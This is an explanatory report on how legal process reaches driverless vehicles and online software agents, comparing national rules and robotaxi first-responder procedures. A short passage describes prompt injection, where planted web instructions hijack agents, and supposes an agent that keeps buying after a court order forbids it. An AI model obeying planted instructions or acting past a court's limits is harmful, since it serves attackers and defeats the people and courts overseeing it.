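# Making autonomous agents answerable to legal process in real time

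## What legal process needs from the one it is addressed to

Legal process is any formal demand that the law can enforce, such as a traffic citation, a court order, a subpoena, a warrant, or a fire commander's instruction to clear a street. Lawmakers wrote the rules for these demands assuming a human recipient who has a name and an address, can read the paper or hear the siren, and has something to lose by ignoring the demand. Driverless taxis now carry passengers on public roads, and software agents book and buy things online unattended. When such a system breaks a traffic rule, blocks a fire engine, or keeps buying after a court has forbidden it, an official has to reach the system, or someone who controls it, in time to make a difference.

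An AI agent here means a system that chooses and takes actions towards a goal without a human approving each one. Its answerable person is the human or company that the law holds responsible for what it does. Much of the difficulty is in quickly tracing the agent to that person, and then reaching the agent through them.

### Four kinds of process

In California, a police officer issues a citation by writing a "notice to appear" with the person's name and address, the vehicle's licence number, the offence, and the time and place of the court date (Vehicle Code section 40500, FindLaw). The driver goes free by signing a promise to appear (section 40504, Justia, *2023 California Code*, 2023). Breaking that promise is a misdemeanour, whatever happens to the original charge (section 40508, FindLaw, *California Code, Vehicle Code*).

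An order from a court or regulator requires its recipient to do something or to stop doing something. In US federal courts, a judge may issue a preliminary injunction after notice to the other side. If waiting would cause immediate and irreparable injury, the judge may instead issue a temporary restraining order without that notice. *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)* of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets out both powers, and a party who disobeys risks being punished for contempt. Among regulators, an authorised inspector can declare a truck, its driver or a whole haulage operation "out of service", and section 2800 of the Vehicle Code makes it unlawful to keep operating after that.

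A subpoena commands a person to testify or to hand over documents or data. A court clerk or a lawyer entitled to practise in that court issues it, and under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure's *Rule 45. Subpoena*, anyone who ignores it without adequate excuse can be held in contempt. A warrant is also used to obtain evidence, but it depends less on cooperation, because a judge authorises officers to search whether or not the owner helps.

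An emergency directive comes from a police officer, firefighter or dispatcher who needs something to happen at once. Its familiar form is a shouted order or a raised hand. In California it is unlawful to wilfully disobey a uniformed police officer enforcing the Vehicle Code or, under *Cal. Veh. Code § 2801*, a firefighter wearing a badge or insignia and protecting the crew and its equipment. A newer form is the emergency geofencing message, an electronic directive to a company to keep its driverless vehicles out of a marked area. A company whose vehicles enter the area anyway may have its permit restricted or suspended, according to *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the California Department of Motor Vehicles' announcement of its current rules.

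### Five conditions

All four kinds of legal process assume that the official can identify and reach the recipient, and that the recipient has good reason to believe the demand is genuine, can comply, and stands to suffer for refusing. No statute lists these conditions together, but much procedural law exists to secure one or another of them.

Identification is particularly important in traffic law. A promise to appear, without evidence that the signer is who he says he is, "signifies little", as the California Court of Appeal put it in *People v. Monroe* (1993), quoting an older case. An officer may take a thumbprint from a driver who has no identification, or arrest the driver. In *People v. McKay*, in an opinion by Baxter (2002), the California Supreme Court upheld the arrest of a cyclist stopped for riding the wrong way down a residential street, an infraction with a maximum fine of $100.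 The cyclist had no identification but gave his name and date of birth. The deputy arrested him, and the patrol car's computer afterwards returned an address and a description that fitted. For seventeen years California even let police search a car without a warrant to find a driver's identification, which no other state allowed. The same court ended that rule in *People v. Lopez*, where Kruger (2019) noted that an officer unsatisfied with a driver's identification may have grounds to arrest instead of citing.

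Legal process reaches its recipient through service, the formal delivery of papers in a way the law accepts as notice. Whoever serves a subpoena must deliver a copy to the named person. The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure's *Rule 4. Summons* allows a summons, the paper that brings a defendant into a civil suit, to be delivered to the defendant in person, to a suitable resident of the defendant's home or to an authorised agent. An injunction binds only those who have actual notice of it.

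The signs that legal process is genuine are mostly physical. A summons bears the clerk's signature and the court's seal. Under *Vehicle Code section 2800.1* (Public.Law), fleeing a police car is an offence only if the car shows a lit red lamp, sounds its siren as reasonably necessary, carries distinctive markings and has a uniformed officer driving. For an officer on a bicycle, the section requires a horn of at least 115 decibels.

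The rules make exceptions for some people who cannot comply. A federal court must cancel or modify a subpoena that leaves no reasonable time to obey it, and in California, disobeying an officer or a firefighter is an offence only if the refusal is wilful. A driver who flees can be punished with up to a year in county jail.

### An ordinary traffic stop

A driver runs a red light. The officer behind her switches on his lamp and siren, and she pulls over. She hands over her licence, as section 12951 of the Vehicle Code (on FindLaw) requires her to do on demand. The officer looks at it, checks for outstanding warrants, and inspects her registration and proof of insurance. *Chapter 10*, a guide to traffic stops from the Alameda County District Attorney's Office, describes these routine inquiries. The officer writes the notice, she signs it, and he lets her drive away.

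Neither the officer nor the driver has thought about service or authentication. He knows whom to address and where to find her because she is in the driver's seat. She can see his uniform and turn the wheel, and a court can punish her if she breaks her promise.

Some legal process works without a face-to-face meeting. When a traffic camera catches a violation, the authorities mail a notice within 15 days to the registered owner's address on file, under a provision available on FindLaw. The number plate and vehicle register identify the owner, so no officer has to stop the driver to deliver the notice. But a letter can only deal with a violation that is already over, so it cannot be used to stop a moving car.

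### The same stop with no driver

Engineers grade automated driving on a scale from SAE International, which the California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) calls the leading standard in the field. At level 4, which includes today's driverless taxis, the system does all the driving within set limits, such as a mapped part of a city or certain weather. If something fails, it brings the car to safety without relying on a human to take over. A level 5 system would do the same on any road and in any conditions that a human driver could manage.

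A car that cannot continue its trip should reach a minimal risk condition. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of the state's regulations, defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. The definition concerns safety, not obedience, so a stopped car that is blocking the doors of a fire station may well satisfy it.

The regulations distinguish two jobs for the humans who support these cars from a distance. A remote assistant gives the vehicle information, advice or a revised goal, or alerts it that it needs to fall back to a minimal risk condition, while the vehicle keeps driving itself. A remote driver steers, brakes or accelerates in real time. The term "remote operator" covers both. If an officer wants a car reversed ten feet past a hose, a remote driver can do it, but a remote assistant can only set the vehicle a new task and wait for its software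 to find a way.

If a driverless taxi runs a red light, police can trace its plate to a company with a state permit, but they cannot identify a driver. California's regulations define a driver as the natural person who drives or physically controls the vehicle when it is not in autonomous mode, so under that definition a taxi driving itself has none. Nobody can show a licence or sign a promise to appear. Police in San Bruno, California, faced this problem in 2025 when they stopped a driverless taxi and could not write it a ticket.

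The company is also easy to reach by post, but reaching the car in the street requires a channel that somebody has built. Since July 2026, California has required a dedicated telephone line and a voice device in the car, each connecting emergency officials to a human within 30 seconds, under section 38751 on FindLaw. Both the car's software and the remote operator now have to establish that an order is genuine. The software must recognise lamps, uniforms and hand signals that a person reads at a glance, while the operator hears a voice on the telephone and cannot inspect a badge. The car can comply only in part, since it can usually stop but may need human help to move as an officer directs.

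That leaves punishment, which has to fall on the company. Under *Vehicle Code section 38752*, as published by Public.Law, an officer who sees a violation can issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer, which must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours. Critics quoted by the trucking magazine Land Line objected that the act behind this procedure did not specify what happens to a company that receives a notice. KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* reports that the DMV has since said repeated or severe noncompliance may lead to measures up to the suspension or revocation of a permit. That is a real threat to a business, but it is slower and less certain than the one facing a driver who ignores a ticket.

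### A software agent that buys online

The taxi has a known company behind it, but a software agent may have none, or several. Suppose a shopper tells an agent to buy concert tickets. The developer is the company that built the model or system. The deployer is the company that put it to work, perhaps as a shopping service. The principal is the person or company the agent acts for, here the shopper. One firm may be both developer and deployer, and any of the three could be the answerable person.

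Suppose further that the agent buys more tickets than the law allows and the seller gets a court order to stop it. The first failure is identification, because the seller sees only an account name, a network address and a card number, which may not even reveal that software is doing the buying. Online agents have no equivalent of a number plate, although researchers have proposed agent IDs, which are verifiable identifiers linked to information about who is responsible. The card will often lead to the principal, but the seller may have to subpoena the bank for the name, and the concert may be over by then.

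The seller could post a message on its own website and the agent might well read it, but the law does not recognise the agent, so nobody would have been served. The agent would also have little basis for treating the message as genuine. Attackers plant instructions in web pages to hijack the agents that read them, a technique known as prompt injection, so a careful developer trains its agent to disregard commands from strangers. A genuine court order on the page would look much like an attack, and agents have no settled way to check a court's seal.

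Of the conditions for legal process, the ability to comply applies best to autonomous agents. Halting a program is easier than moving a car out of a lane. But only someone with control of the system can halt it, other copies may be running elsewhere, and stopping does not return the tickets. Punishing the agent itself would achieve nothing, because it has no money or liberty to lose and the deployer can start another copy in seconds. The penalty has to reach one of the humans or companies behind it, and the seller has not yet identified them.

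### A demand to a person, obeyed by a machine

In both cases the underlying problem is that an AI agent is not a legal person, so it cannot owe a fine or appear as a defendant. The federal rule on summonses explains how to serve individuals, minors, companies, associations and governments, but not software. In these rules, "agent" means a person or company acting for another. An injunction binds a party's "officers, agents, servants, employees, and attorneys" and "other persons" working in concert with them, and it would be a strain to read that list as including a computer program.

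Corporations once posed a similar problem, since a corporation cannot physically receive papers. The solution was to serve an officer or an appointed agent, who could tell the employees what the court required. Employees can read an order and change what they do. An order concerning an AI agent also goes to a person or company, but compliance largely depends on someone turning the order into a command, a setting or a change to the software, and on the AI agent then behaving accordingly.

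The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* records that commenters thought a draft of the geofencing rules went beyond the statute. The department reworded the draft to require the manufacturer to "issue direction to its fleet" to leave or avoid the area. Under that wording, a company seems to comply by sending the right instruction on time, even if one vehicle then fails to leave. The DMV's warning about permits, however, concerns where the vehicles actually go.

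When a party refuses to do what a court has ordered, the court can appoint someone else to do it at that party's expense. This old remedy works well for signing a deed. Applying it to an AI agent would require an appointee who has the passwords and knows the system well enough to use them.

### What "real time" means

A demand works in real time if the agent complies while the conduct at issue is still going on. The rules set very different time limits.

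| Kind of process | Time limits |
|---|---|
| Emergency directive | 30 seconds for a human to answer the company's line; two minutes for the company to direct its fleet out of an area |
| Citation | Written at the roadside during the stop; 15 days to post a camera notice; 72 hours for a manufacturer to pass on a notice of noncompliance |
| Court order | A restraining order issued without notice bears the hour of issue and lapses within 14 days unless extended; the other side can seek to dissolve it on two days' notice |
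| Subpoena | Up to 14 days to object to handing over documents or data, then a motion to the court if the dispute goes on |

Fourteen days is about 40,000 times as long as 30 seconds, but a car can travel far even within the short limits. At 25 miles an hour, it covers 1,100 feet in the 30 seconds allowed for answering the telephone, and more than three-quarters of a mile in two minutes.

The long time limits in legal process exist partly to protect the recipient. Two weeks gives the recipient of a subpoena time to object and a judge time to rule. A court that acts without notice needs sworn facts to justify it, and must hold a hearing on a longer injunction as soon as possible. An emergency directive allows no hearing beforehand, so the recipient must obey first and argue later. That is tolerable only if the recipient can tell a real directive from a false one.

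The kind of process roughly fits the speed of a human driver's conduct, but not an online agent's. The agent can place hundreds of orders in a minute, while the usual tool for finding out who sent it is the subpoena, the slowest of the four. The 30-second and two-minute duties, the fastest in the table, bind only the manufacturers of autonomous vehicles.

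## Choosing who answers for a driverless vehicle

Before an officer can write a ticket for a driverless vehicle, a legislature has to decide who legally takes the driver's place. The candidates are the vehicle's owner, the manufacturer or other company that holds the permit, a company licensed to run the service, and a named human who supervises remotely. Texas, Arizona, California, the United Kingdom, Germany and Japan have made different choices, and some have divided the role.

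A single violation shows the differences. An empty driverless taxi crosses an empty junction two seconds after the light has turned red, and a police officer sees it. Nobody is hurt and nothing is damaged, but a human driver would get a ticket.

### Texas and Arizona: the authorised company or the owner

In 2017 the Texas Legislature made the owner of an automated driving system the vehicle's operator for the purposes of traffic law. But who owned the software in a car someone else had bought could be disputed. The Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807*, passed in 2025, replaced that rule by making the engaged driving system itself "the operator of the vehicle". Under the Act, however, "any citation" goes to the company that holds the state's authorisation for the vehicle or, if there is no authorisation, to the vehicle's owner.

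A company needs authorisation from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles to carry passengers or goods commercially without a human driver. The requirement has been enforceable since 28 May 2026, according to the department's guide, *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. The authorisation is free and does not expire. The applicant declares in writing that each vehicle can obey traffic law, can reach a minimal risk condition, and has a recording device and insurance. It also files a plan with the Department of Public Safety that includes instructions for emergency crews on how to contact a fleet support specialist. If the paperwork meets the requirements, the Department of Motor Vehicles must approve the application. Operating without authorisation is a Class B misdemeanour, and each day is a separate offence.

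The answerable person in Texas therefore needs insurance and a complete application, but the Act does not require proof that this person could pay a large penalty or correct faulty software.

Vehicles in personal use fall outside the authorisation scheme, as TxDMV tells police in a handout. If Texans come to own level 4 cars, an owner whose car runs a red light on its way home from the airport will receive the ticket, even though she is on a plane and cannot change how the car drives. The handout also describes the operator as whoever "causes the Automated Driving System to engage", which is not the statute's definition. An officer relying on that description might look for the person who pressed the button, but under the Act the citation goes to the authorisation holder or owner.

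There is a gap at level 3 as well, where the system drives but a human must be ready to take over. SB 2807 makes a level 3 system the operator too, but its rule on who receives the citation covers only levels 4 and 5.

Arizona adopted a simpler rule earlier. A 2018 executive order by Governor Doug Ducey allowed cars with nobody aboard once the company responsible had filed a written statement. Under the order, whoever tests or operates such a car can receive a traffic citation or other penalty if the car breaks the law. The legislature wrote these rules into statute in 2021.

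### California: the manufacturer

In California, the manufacturer receives both the permit and any notice of noncompliance from an officer, and who owns the car matters less. In the 2025 proposal for its current rules, the California DMV provided for manufacturers supplying the driving system as a service to cars registered to someone else. The manufacturer would still need the permit for testing.

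This puts responsibility on the company that can change the software. The DMV's proposed application form for driverless testing had a space for the version of the driving software, so the department could trace a risk to a particular release. The proposal also required manufacturers applying for that testing to identify every remote driver and remote assistant, each of whom would get a separate permit. A notice for running a red light would still go to the company.

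The statute sets no fine for a notice. A manufacturer can lose its permit for repeated or severe noncompliance, but running one red light at an empty junction is neither.

Congress could override some of these state choices. In 2017 the House passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have stopped states from regulating the design, construction or performance of automated vehicles, but the Senate never passed it. Even that bill largely left traffic law and its enforcement to the states, so Texas and California could probably have kept ticketing different companies. In 2026 both states were still putting their own rules into effect. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators' *Safe Testing and Deployment of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems Guidelines* (2022) offers states voluntary guidance but is neutral on whether they should regulate the technology.

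### The United Kingdom: two companies, and some of their people

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* divides the driver's responsibilities between two kinds of company. An "authorised self-driving entity" has general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to drive safely and legally. If nobody in the vehicle can take over, a licensed operator must also oversee the journey and has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems along the way. Regulations under the Act must aim to ensure that both companies are of good repute, in good financial standing and competent.

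Parliament also made these companies easy to find. A public register will record the self-driving entity for every authorised vehicle, and the government must always have a postal and an electronic address for that entity. A notice counts as received as soon as someone acting for the company could have viewed it, so a company cannot delay receipt by leaving a notice unopened.

Under the Act, a vehicle commits a "traffic infraction" if it does something that would have been an offence, or led to a penalty charge, had an individual been in control. The test allows no proof of that individual's state of mind. Crossing a red light therefore counts, since it is an offence whatever the driver intended, but an offence that requires proof of intent does not. A rule like California's, which punishes only a wilful refusal to obey an officer, would be hard to apply under this test.

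After an infraction, the Secretary of State can send the self-driving entity any of three notices. A compliance notice orders it to reduce the chance of similar infractions, possibly by changing the software. A redress notice orders it to make up for loss, damage, inconvenience or annoyance to other road users. The third orders it to pay a penalty, up to a maximum that the government must set by regulation and may link to the company's turnover. If the company ignores a compliance notice, the penalty can increase daily.

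When two companies are involved, each has a reason to blame the other. The Act therefore protects the self-driving entity only if the infraction was "wholly caused" by the operator's failure to meet its own requirements. Suppose an operator's employee breached those requirements by telling the taxi to cross on red. If that was the whole cause, only the operator would face a penalty, for its breach. If a software fault contributed, the self-driving entity could be penalised as well.

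Individuals are liable under the scheme mainly for withheld or false information. The regulations may require each company to nominate a person, with that person's consent, to be responsible for what it tells the government. If the company withholds safety information or gives false information, the nominee also commits the offence unless they can prove that they took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. The maximum sentence is five years. Senior managers are guilty if they consented to the offence or connived in it. An aggravated offence carries up to 14 years and applies where the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of the kind of incident that later killed or seriously injured someone.

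Putting a car on the road with neither a driver nor licensed oversight is a crime in itself, punishable by up to two years in prison, or life if the car kills someone. In Texas the comparable offence is a misdemeanour.

The Act is more lenient toward private users than SB 2807 is. A person in an authorised car who can take control but is not doing so is the "user-in-charge" and commits no offence through the way the car drives itself. The protection ends if the car prompts her to take over and the time allowed runs out. It also does not cover unpaid tolls, or bad parking if she has left the car.

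Most of this is not yet in force. In June 2026, Jones Day's *Driverless Vehicles on British Roads Operating Under the Self-Driving Pilot Scheme* (2026) gave late 2027 as the expected start of the full regime. Permits for passenger services came first, on 15 May 2026. Lightwood (2026), the minister who announced the permit regulations in *Automated passenger services permitting scheme*, promised that the government would independently assess, monitor and enforce the safety of these services. However, Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93* shows that the government held back section 84, which covers civil sanctions for breaking the permit rules.

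### Germany and Japan: a named supervisor

German law comes closest to putting a person back in the driver's place. The Road Traffic Act (Bundesministerium der Justiz, *Straßenverkehrsgesetz*, 1909, last amended May 2026) requires every driverless vehicle to have "technical supervision" by a natural person who can deactivate it and authorise it to carry out a manoeuvre. The Act does not require the supervisor to watch constantly, and a vehicle qualifies only if it can drive within its approved area without permanent monitoring and can itself obey the traffic rules addressed to drivers.

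The supervisor's role is clearest when the vehicle cannot continue without breaking a traffic rule. If a traffic light is stuck on red, for example, the taxi must put itself into a minimal risk condition, propose a way to continue, and send the supervisor the data needed to judge the proposal. The supervisor must assess the manoeuvre and approve it if the data allow a judgement and road safety is not at risk. The supervisor can also specify a manoeuvre, but the vehicle must check it and refuse if it would endanger people.

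Two companies usually have duties alongside the supervisor. The keeper, roughly the person or business that runs the vehicle on its own account, must maintain it and make sure that somebody performs the supervisor's tasks. The manufacturer must secure the vehicle against attack and give a binding declaration that it meets the Act's technical conditions. The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), the ordinance that sets out the detailed rules, requires the keeper's application for an operating area to include the supervisor's criminal-record certificate and entries from the registers of driving licences and fitness to drive. The authorities can also collect the supervisor's name and proof of qualifications from the keeper.

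If the taxi misreads a working light, as in the example, none of these duties makes the supervisor guilty of running it, because the supervisor approved no manoeuvre and had no duty to be watching. Sections 1d to 1f of the Act do not pass the driver's fine to anyone else either. The authorities can demand the vehicle's data from the keeper. The federal motor transport authority must revoke the manufacturer's operating permit if the vehicles no longer meet the Act's conditions, which include obeying traffic rules, but running a single red light would hardly prove that they no longer do.

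Nobody has tested these provisions on a fleet in regular service. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), by the German Bundestag's research service, reports that no vehicle in Germany held a level 4 operating permit on 27 April 2026, almost five years after the law passed. Level 4 vehicles were running only in trials.

Japan requires both a permit-holding company and a supervisor for driverless vehicles. Since April 2023, its Road Traffic Act has allowed companies to run vehicles with no driver, which it calls "specified automated operation", if they have permission from the prefecture's public safety commission. The company must appoint a supervisor, who rides in the vehicle or monitors it remotely and steps in when, for example, police give directions that the vehicle cannot follow. The supervisor is not legally a driver. When a vehicle commits a violation, the commission deals with the company. It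 can instruct the company to improve, or suspend or cancel its permission.

### The same red light in six places

| Place | Who receives the paper | What the recipient can lose | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | The authorisation holder | The fine on the ticket | Authorisation enforceable since May |
| Arizona | The company testing or operating the car | The fine on the ticket, or another penalty | In statute since 2021 |
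| California | The manufacturer | No set fine; the permit, if violations are repeated or severe | In force since July |
| United Kingdom | The self-driving entity, unless the operator was wholly to blame | A penalty that may depend on turnover, the cost of ordered changes, and possibly the authorisation | Full regime expected from late 2027 |
| Germany | The keeper, as a demand for data | Nothing directly; the manufacturer's operating permit, if the vehicles no longer qualify | In force, but no level 4 operating permits by late April |
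| Japan | The permit-holding company | Its permission, after instructions to improve | In force since 2023 |

In none of the six does a human being personally take the ticket for this violation.

### Is a company enough?

The practical case for holding a company responsible is strong. A ticket may make one motorist more careful, but it doesn't change how others drive. Many cars in a driverless fleet run the same software, so a fault that sends one through a red light can send the others through too. Only a company can correct the fault in all of them, and a company is more likely than an employee to have the money to compensate someone who is hurt.

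The objection to making a company answerable is that it can't be imprisoned or get points on a licence, and it may treat a fine set for private motorists as a small running cost. The UK Act answers the concern about fines well, since a penalty linked to turnover can hurt a large company and a compliance notice can require a repair whatever the fine. Losing a permit can also hurt a company far more than losing a licence hurts a driver, because it can take a whole fleet off the road.

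A sanction that severe is hard to use for small offences, though. Points work on motorists because they add up, so each minor violation matters more than the last. Texas has no such scale, and its motor vehicle department can act against an authorisation on safety grounds only if a vehicle is in unsafe condition and its operation has caused, or is likely to cause, serious bodily injury. The department warns that it is unlikely to act in lesser cases, so a company there could collect red-light tickets for a long time without putting its authorisation at risk. California's test of repeated or severe noncompliance is closer to a points system, and in the UK a single infraction is legal ground for changing, suspending or withdrawing an authorisation. For ordinary traffic offences, a scale of sanctions between the ticket and the loss of the permit would probably do more than the threat of prison.

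### Is it fair to name a person?

Prison matters more for dishonesty, because a fine paid by shareholders may not deter the people in a company who hide a known defect, whereas a named individual can be prosecuted.

A technical supervisor could be blamed for something he could not control. He does not write the software, and may first learn of a red-light violation when the police call. German law guards against this by requiring an injured person to show that the supervisor at least negligently breached one of his own duties. The law presumes that a human driver who causes damage was at fault unless he proves otherwise, but the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages explain that this presumption does not apply to the supervisor. The keeper is liable without fault, and lawmakers doubled the liability limit for personal injury caused by automated driving to €10 million.

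That protects both the supervisor and the victim, but it can leave no one answerable when there is no victim. At the empty junction, the keeper has nothing to compensate and the supervisor has done nothing wrong. The more fairly the law treats the supervisor, the less it can hold him responsible in the driver's place, and some company still has to answer for the software's mistakes.

The UK's use of a nominated individual is easier to defend, because he answers for information that he can check before it goes to the government. But the Act itself requires only the person's consent, so unless the regulations demand seniority, a company could nominate a junior employee with little power to make engineers disclose a problem. A due diligence defence might protect him from conviction, and the managers above him would be guilty only if prosecutors could prove that they consented to the offence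 or connived in it.

The case for holding private owners answerable is the weakest. They are easy to trace through the number plate and could in principle recover the fine from the manufacturer under the contract of sale, but few buyers can negotiate such a term or prove a software fault. Kleemann and Arzt (2021) similarly argued in *Das Gesetz zum „autonomen“ Fahren in Deutschland* that a private person could hardly fulfil the duties of a keeper under German law. The German government assumed in its bill, published by the Deutscher Bundestag, that private citizens would not be keepers of such vehicles for the foreseeable future. That assumption is reasonable for taxis and buses, but it would no longer be reasonable once manufacturers sold driverless cars to families. Under existing Texas law, those families would be liable for the tickets.

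A named supervisor is useful even if nobody ever punishes him. Fines and software changes can come later, but a police officer needs someone who can immediately stop a taxi that is about to drive into a crime scene. German law defines the supervisor as someone who can do this. The UK Act leaves what an operator must be able to do during a journey to regulations. Texas's SB 2807 requires only that the company's plan explain how to contact a support specialist while the vehicle is operating, and does not require that the specialist be able to stop it.

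## Stopping a driverless vehicle and reaching a human operator

To pull over a driverless taxi, a police officer has to make it stop, then find a human who can confirm that it will stay stopped. Companies write first responder interaction plans that explain how police and fire crews can contact, stop, move and disable their vehicles. Texas and California both require these plans.

### A stop, step by step

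Tesla's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan*, issued in April 2026, covers the company's driverless Model Y taxis. To stop one, an officer pulls up behind it and switches on lights and siren. Using cameras and sound detection, the taxi's software has to recognise an emergency vehicle and work out whether to let it pass or stop for it. For a passing fire engine, the taxi should slow down, give way or pull over. If a police car stays behind it with lights and siren on, the taxi should park at the first safe place, avoiding private driveways. On a highway it first moves to the rightmost lane, and Tesla warns that it might then take some time to find somewhere to stop, a delay that could look like an attempt to flee if a human were driving.

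Once parked, the taxi should leave autonomous mode and flash its hazard lights at about twice the normal rate. Tesla asks officers to wait for this signal, because flashing at the normal rate may only mean that the taxi is picking up or dropping off a passenger. But a taxi with a connection or hardware fault also flashes rapidly while it is still trying to pull over, so Tesla advises caution until its representative gives the all-clear. The officer can also check that "SELF-DRIVING" has disappeared from the top left corner of the front touchscreen.

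The front windows roll down and the car opens a voice call to Tesla's support staff, so the officer can talk to them from the window. If the call fails, the officer can touch a support icon on either screen or phone the support staff. A caller has to give a name, agency and badge number, the vehicle's plate or identification number, and the location.

The Tesla representative can unlock the doors, lower more windows and open the glovebox, which holds the registration and proof of insurance. The representative can see who is inside through a cabin camera, and who is standing outside through a camera on the pillar between the front and rear doors. The representative can also move the car remotely or return it to autonomous mode.

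Next, the officer makes sure the car cannot drive away. Tesla recommends asking the representative to immobilise it, boxing it in on all sides with obstacles its cameras can see, and chocking the wheels. Keeping a cabin door open should also stop the car from driving itself. If nobody answers the call, the officer should box the car in before touching it. As a last resort, a firefighter can disable the car completely by opening the bonnet and cutting a section out of a cable called the first responder loop.

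If the taxi is in a dangerous place, the representative tries to move it first. If that fails, an officer in uniform can ask for control of the vehicle and hold a badge up to the pillar camera to prove his identity to the company. If the representative is satisfied, the officer gets in and drives. Otherwise a crew has to lift or tow the car. When the stop is over, the officer tells Tesla, and the taxi can return to service.

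An officer directing traffic at a junction uses hand signals rather than a siren. Tesla designs its taxi to respond to clearly visible hand signals and to follow a path marked with cones. Waymo, which runs California's largest robotaxi service, claims in its *Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2025) that its cars also respond to "customary" instructions from first responders. Both companies are describing what they designed the software to do, not how often it succeeds.

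### Every company does it differently

An officer who has learned Tesla's signals could easily misread a Waymo. Its hazard lights come on whenever it has pulled over or stopped for a long time, whether or not it is ready to drive off. Waymo suggests that officers try changing gear to check that the car is in manual mode. Its remote staff work in either an assistance team, which supports the cars, or an event response team, which talks to first responders. Neither team's listed duties include steering the car. To get it moved, an officer can either ask the staff to authorise manual mode or wait for Waymo's roadside crew.

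Zoox's taxi has no steering wheel. According to Zoox's *Law Enforcement Interaction Plan* (2025), only a Zoox employee can switch off autonomous mode, remotely or at the scene. If the taxi cannot move under its own power, it has to go onto a flatbed truck, with a skate under each wheel. It weighs 5,842 pounds, too much for a few officers to push aside. When no support crew is available, Zoox allows a vehicle with push bumpers to move it, although this may damage the sensors. Axios Austin quoted an Austin fire department official who had told the company that firefighters needed control of the vehicle.

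If staff at the developer Motional are unavailable in an emergency, responders can release a red stop button, turn a key to manual mode and drive the car themselves.

| Company | Sign that the car is not driving itself | How to reach staff | How an officer can drive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | Rapid hazard lights, and no "SELF-DRIVING" on the screen | Voice call at the window, touchscreen or telephone | Staff check a badge on camera and grant access |
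| Waymo | The gears respond | Hotline, a code on the window to scan, or buttons on the steering wheel | Staff authorise manual mode |
| Zoox | Lights on the service bay are off, orange or purple instead of green | Speaker at the doors or telephone | It has no steering wheel |
| Motional | The console is set to "M" | Telephone | A key in the car's console, if staff are unavailable |

A thief could also use a key, so Tesla and Waymo have a good reason to check identities first. But unlike a key, their approach makes the officer depend on a working connection and available company staff, and both may be missing in a disaster.

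The variety of plans is a burden on officers. In February 2026 the Texas Department of Public Safety's *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) listed 18 plans from 16 companies. Waymo alone reports having trained more than 35,000 first responders in person at over 150 agencies. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the car industry's trade association, commented on an earlier draft of California's rules in *California DMV Draft Regulations for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). It proposed a single training course run by the Highway Patrol or another central body, which would save officers from attending a separate course for each company. A common signal for "safe to approach" would probably help more, because an officer at the side of a motorway at night is unlikely to remember which company uses which lights.

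### What California has required since July 2026

California lets companies design most of the procedure but sets minimum standards for the human operator. Section 228.08(c)(10) of the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the manufacturer of a driverless vehicle weighing up to 10,000 pounds when loaded to certify that it meets the 30-second limits for the emergency telephone line and the in-car voice device. The line must be available whenever the vehicle is on a public road. Whoever answers must have "situational awareness" of the vehicle, and the company must have remote staff who can immobilise it, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs. The same section contains the rules on emergency geofencing messages.

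The regulation joins the three abilities of the remote staff with "or", so a manufacturer could argue that staff need only be able to immobilise a car. That would be little use to a fire crew that needs the car moved. The regulations also do not require a manual override. If a car has one, police and firefighters must be able to use it and the manufacturer must train them, but a car without a steering wheel is lawful if it meets federal safety standards or has an exemption from them.

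The manufacturer must also certify that it continuously monitors the car and its communication link, using a redundant network, and must describe what the car will do if the link fails. The rule does not require the backup network to have a separate power supply, so a car that uses two mobile networks could lose both in the same power cut.

The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* sets the staff rules, which also apply to companies running a commercial service. A remote driver, who steers or brakes from a distance, needs an individual permit, a licence held for at least three years and a nearly clean driving record. Anyone convicted of drink-driving in the past ten years is ineligible. The manufacturer must explain how it will prevent fatigue.

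A remote assistant, who only advises the car, needs a valid driving licence and training for each type of request, but no permit. This is less strict than the department's 2025 proposal, which would have required permits for assistants too. The lower standard makes sense if an assistant's mistakes are less dangerous than a driver's, but an assistant who tells a car to proceed through a fire scene can still do serious harm.

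California requires both kinds of remote operator to be able to bring a car to a controlled stop where it is. During a traffic stop, they must also obey police commands and may not move the vehicle until an officer tells them to. For that part of the stop, a human again has a driver's duties, which the officer can rely on.

The article also covers the first responder interaction plan, which must include contact details and a way to identify the car, and explain how to approach it, check that autonomous mode is off, find passengers, cut the power and clear the road. The manufacturer must review the plan at least once a year and update it in light of incidents. California does not standardise these procedures, so two companies can meet every requirement with incompatible ones.

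### What it takes to answer in 30 seconds

Whether a company can keep the 30-second promise depends on how many people it has on duty. Suppose, using invented figures, that its emergency line has 5 operators and receives 20 calls an hour, each lasting 6 minutes on average. The calls amount to 120 minutes of work an hour, enough to occupy two people full time. Five operators may not always be enough, though, because calls arrive at random and sometimes bunch together.

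Call centres estimate the effect of this bunching with the Erlang C formula. If *c* is the number of operators and *a* is the average number who are busy, the chance that a new caller has to wait at all is:

*P* = *A* / (*S* + *A*)

where *A* = (*a*^*c* / *c*!) × *c* / (*c* − *a*), and *S* is the sum of *a*^*k* / *k*! for every whole number *k* from 0 to *c* − 1.

With *a* = 2 and *c* = 5, *A* is 0.444 and *S* is 7, so about 6% of callers have to wait. The share still waiting after 30 seconds is that 6% multiplied by *e* raised to the power −(*c* − *a*) × 30/360, where 360 is the average call length in seconds. That factor is 0.78, so a little under 5% of callers wait longer than the limit.

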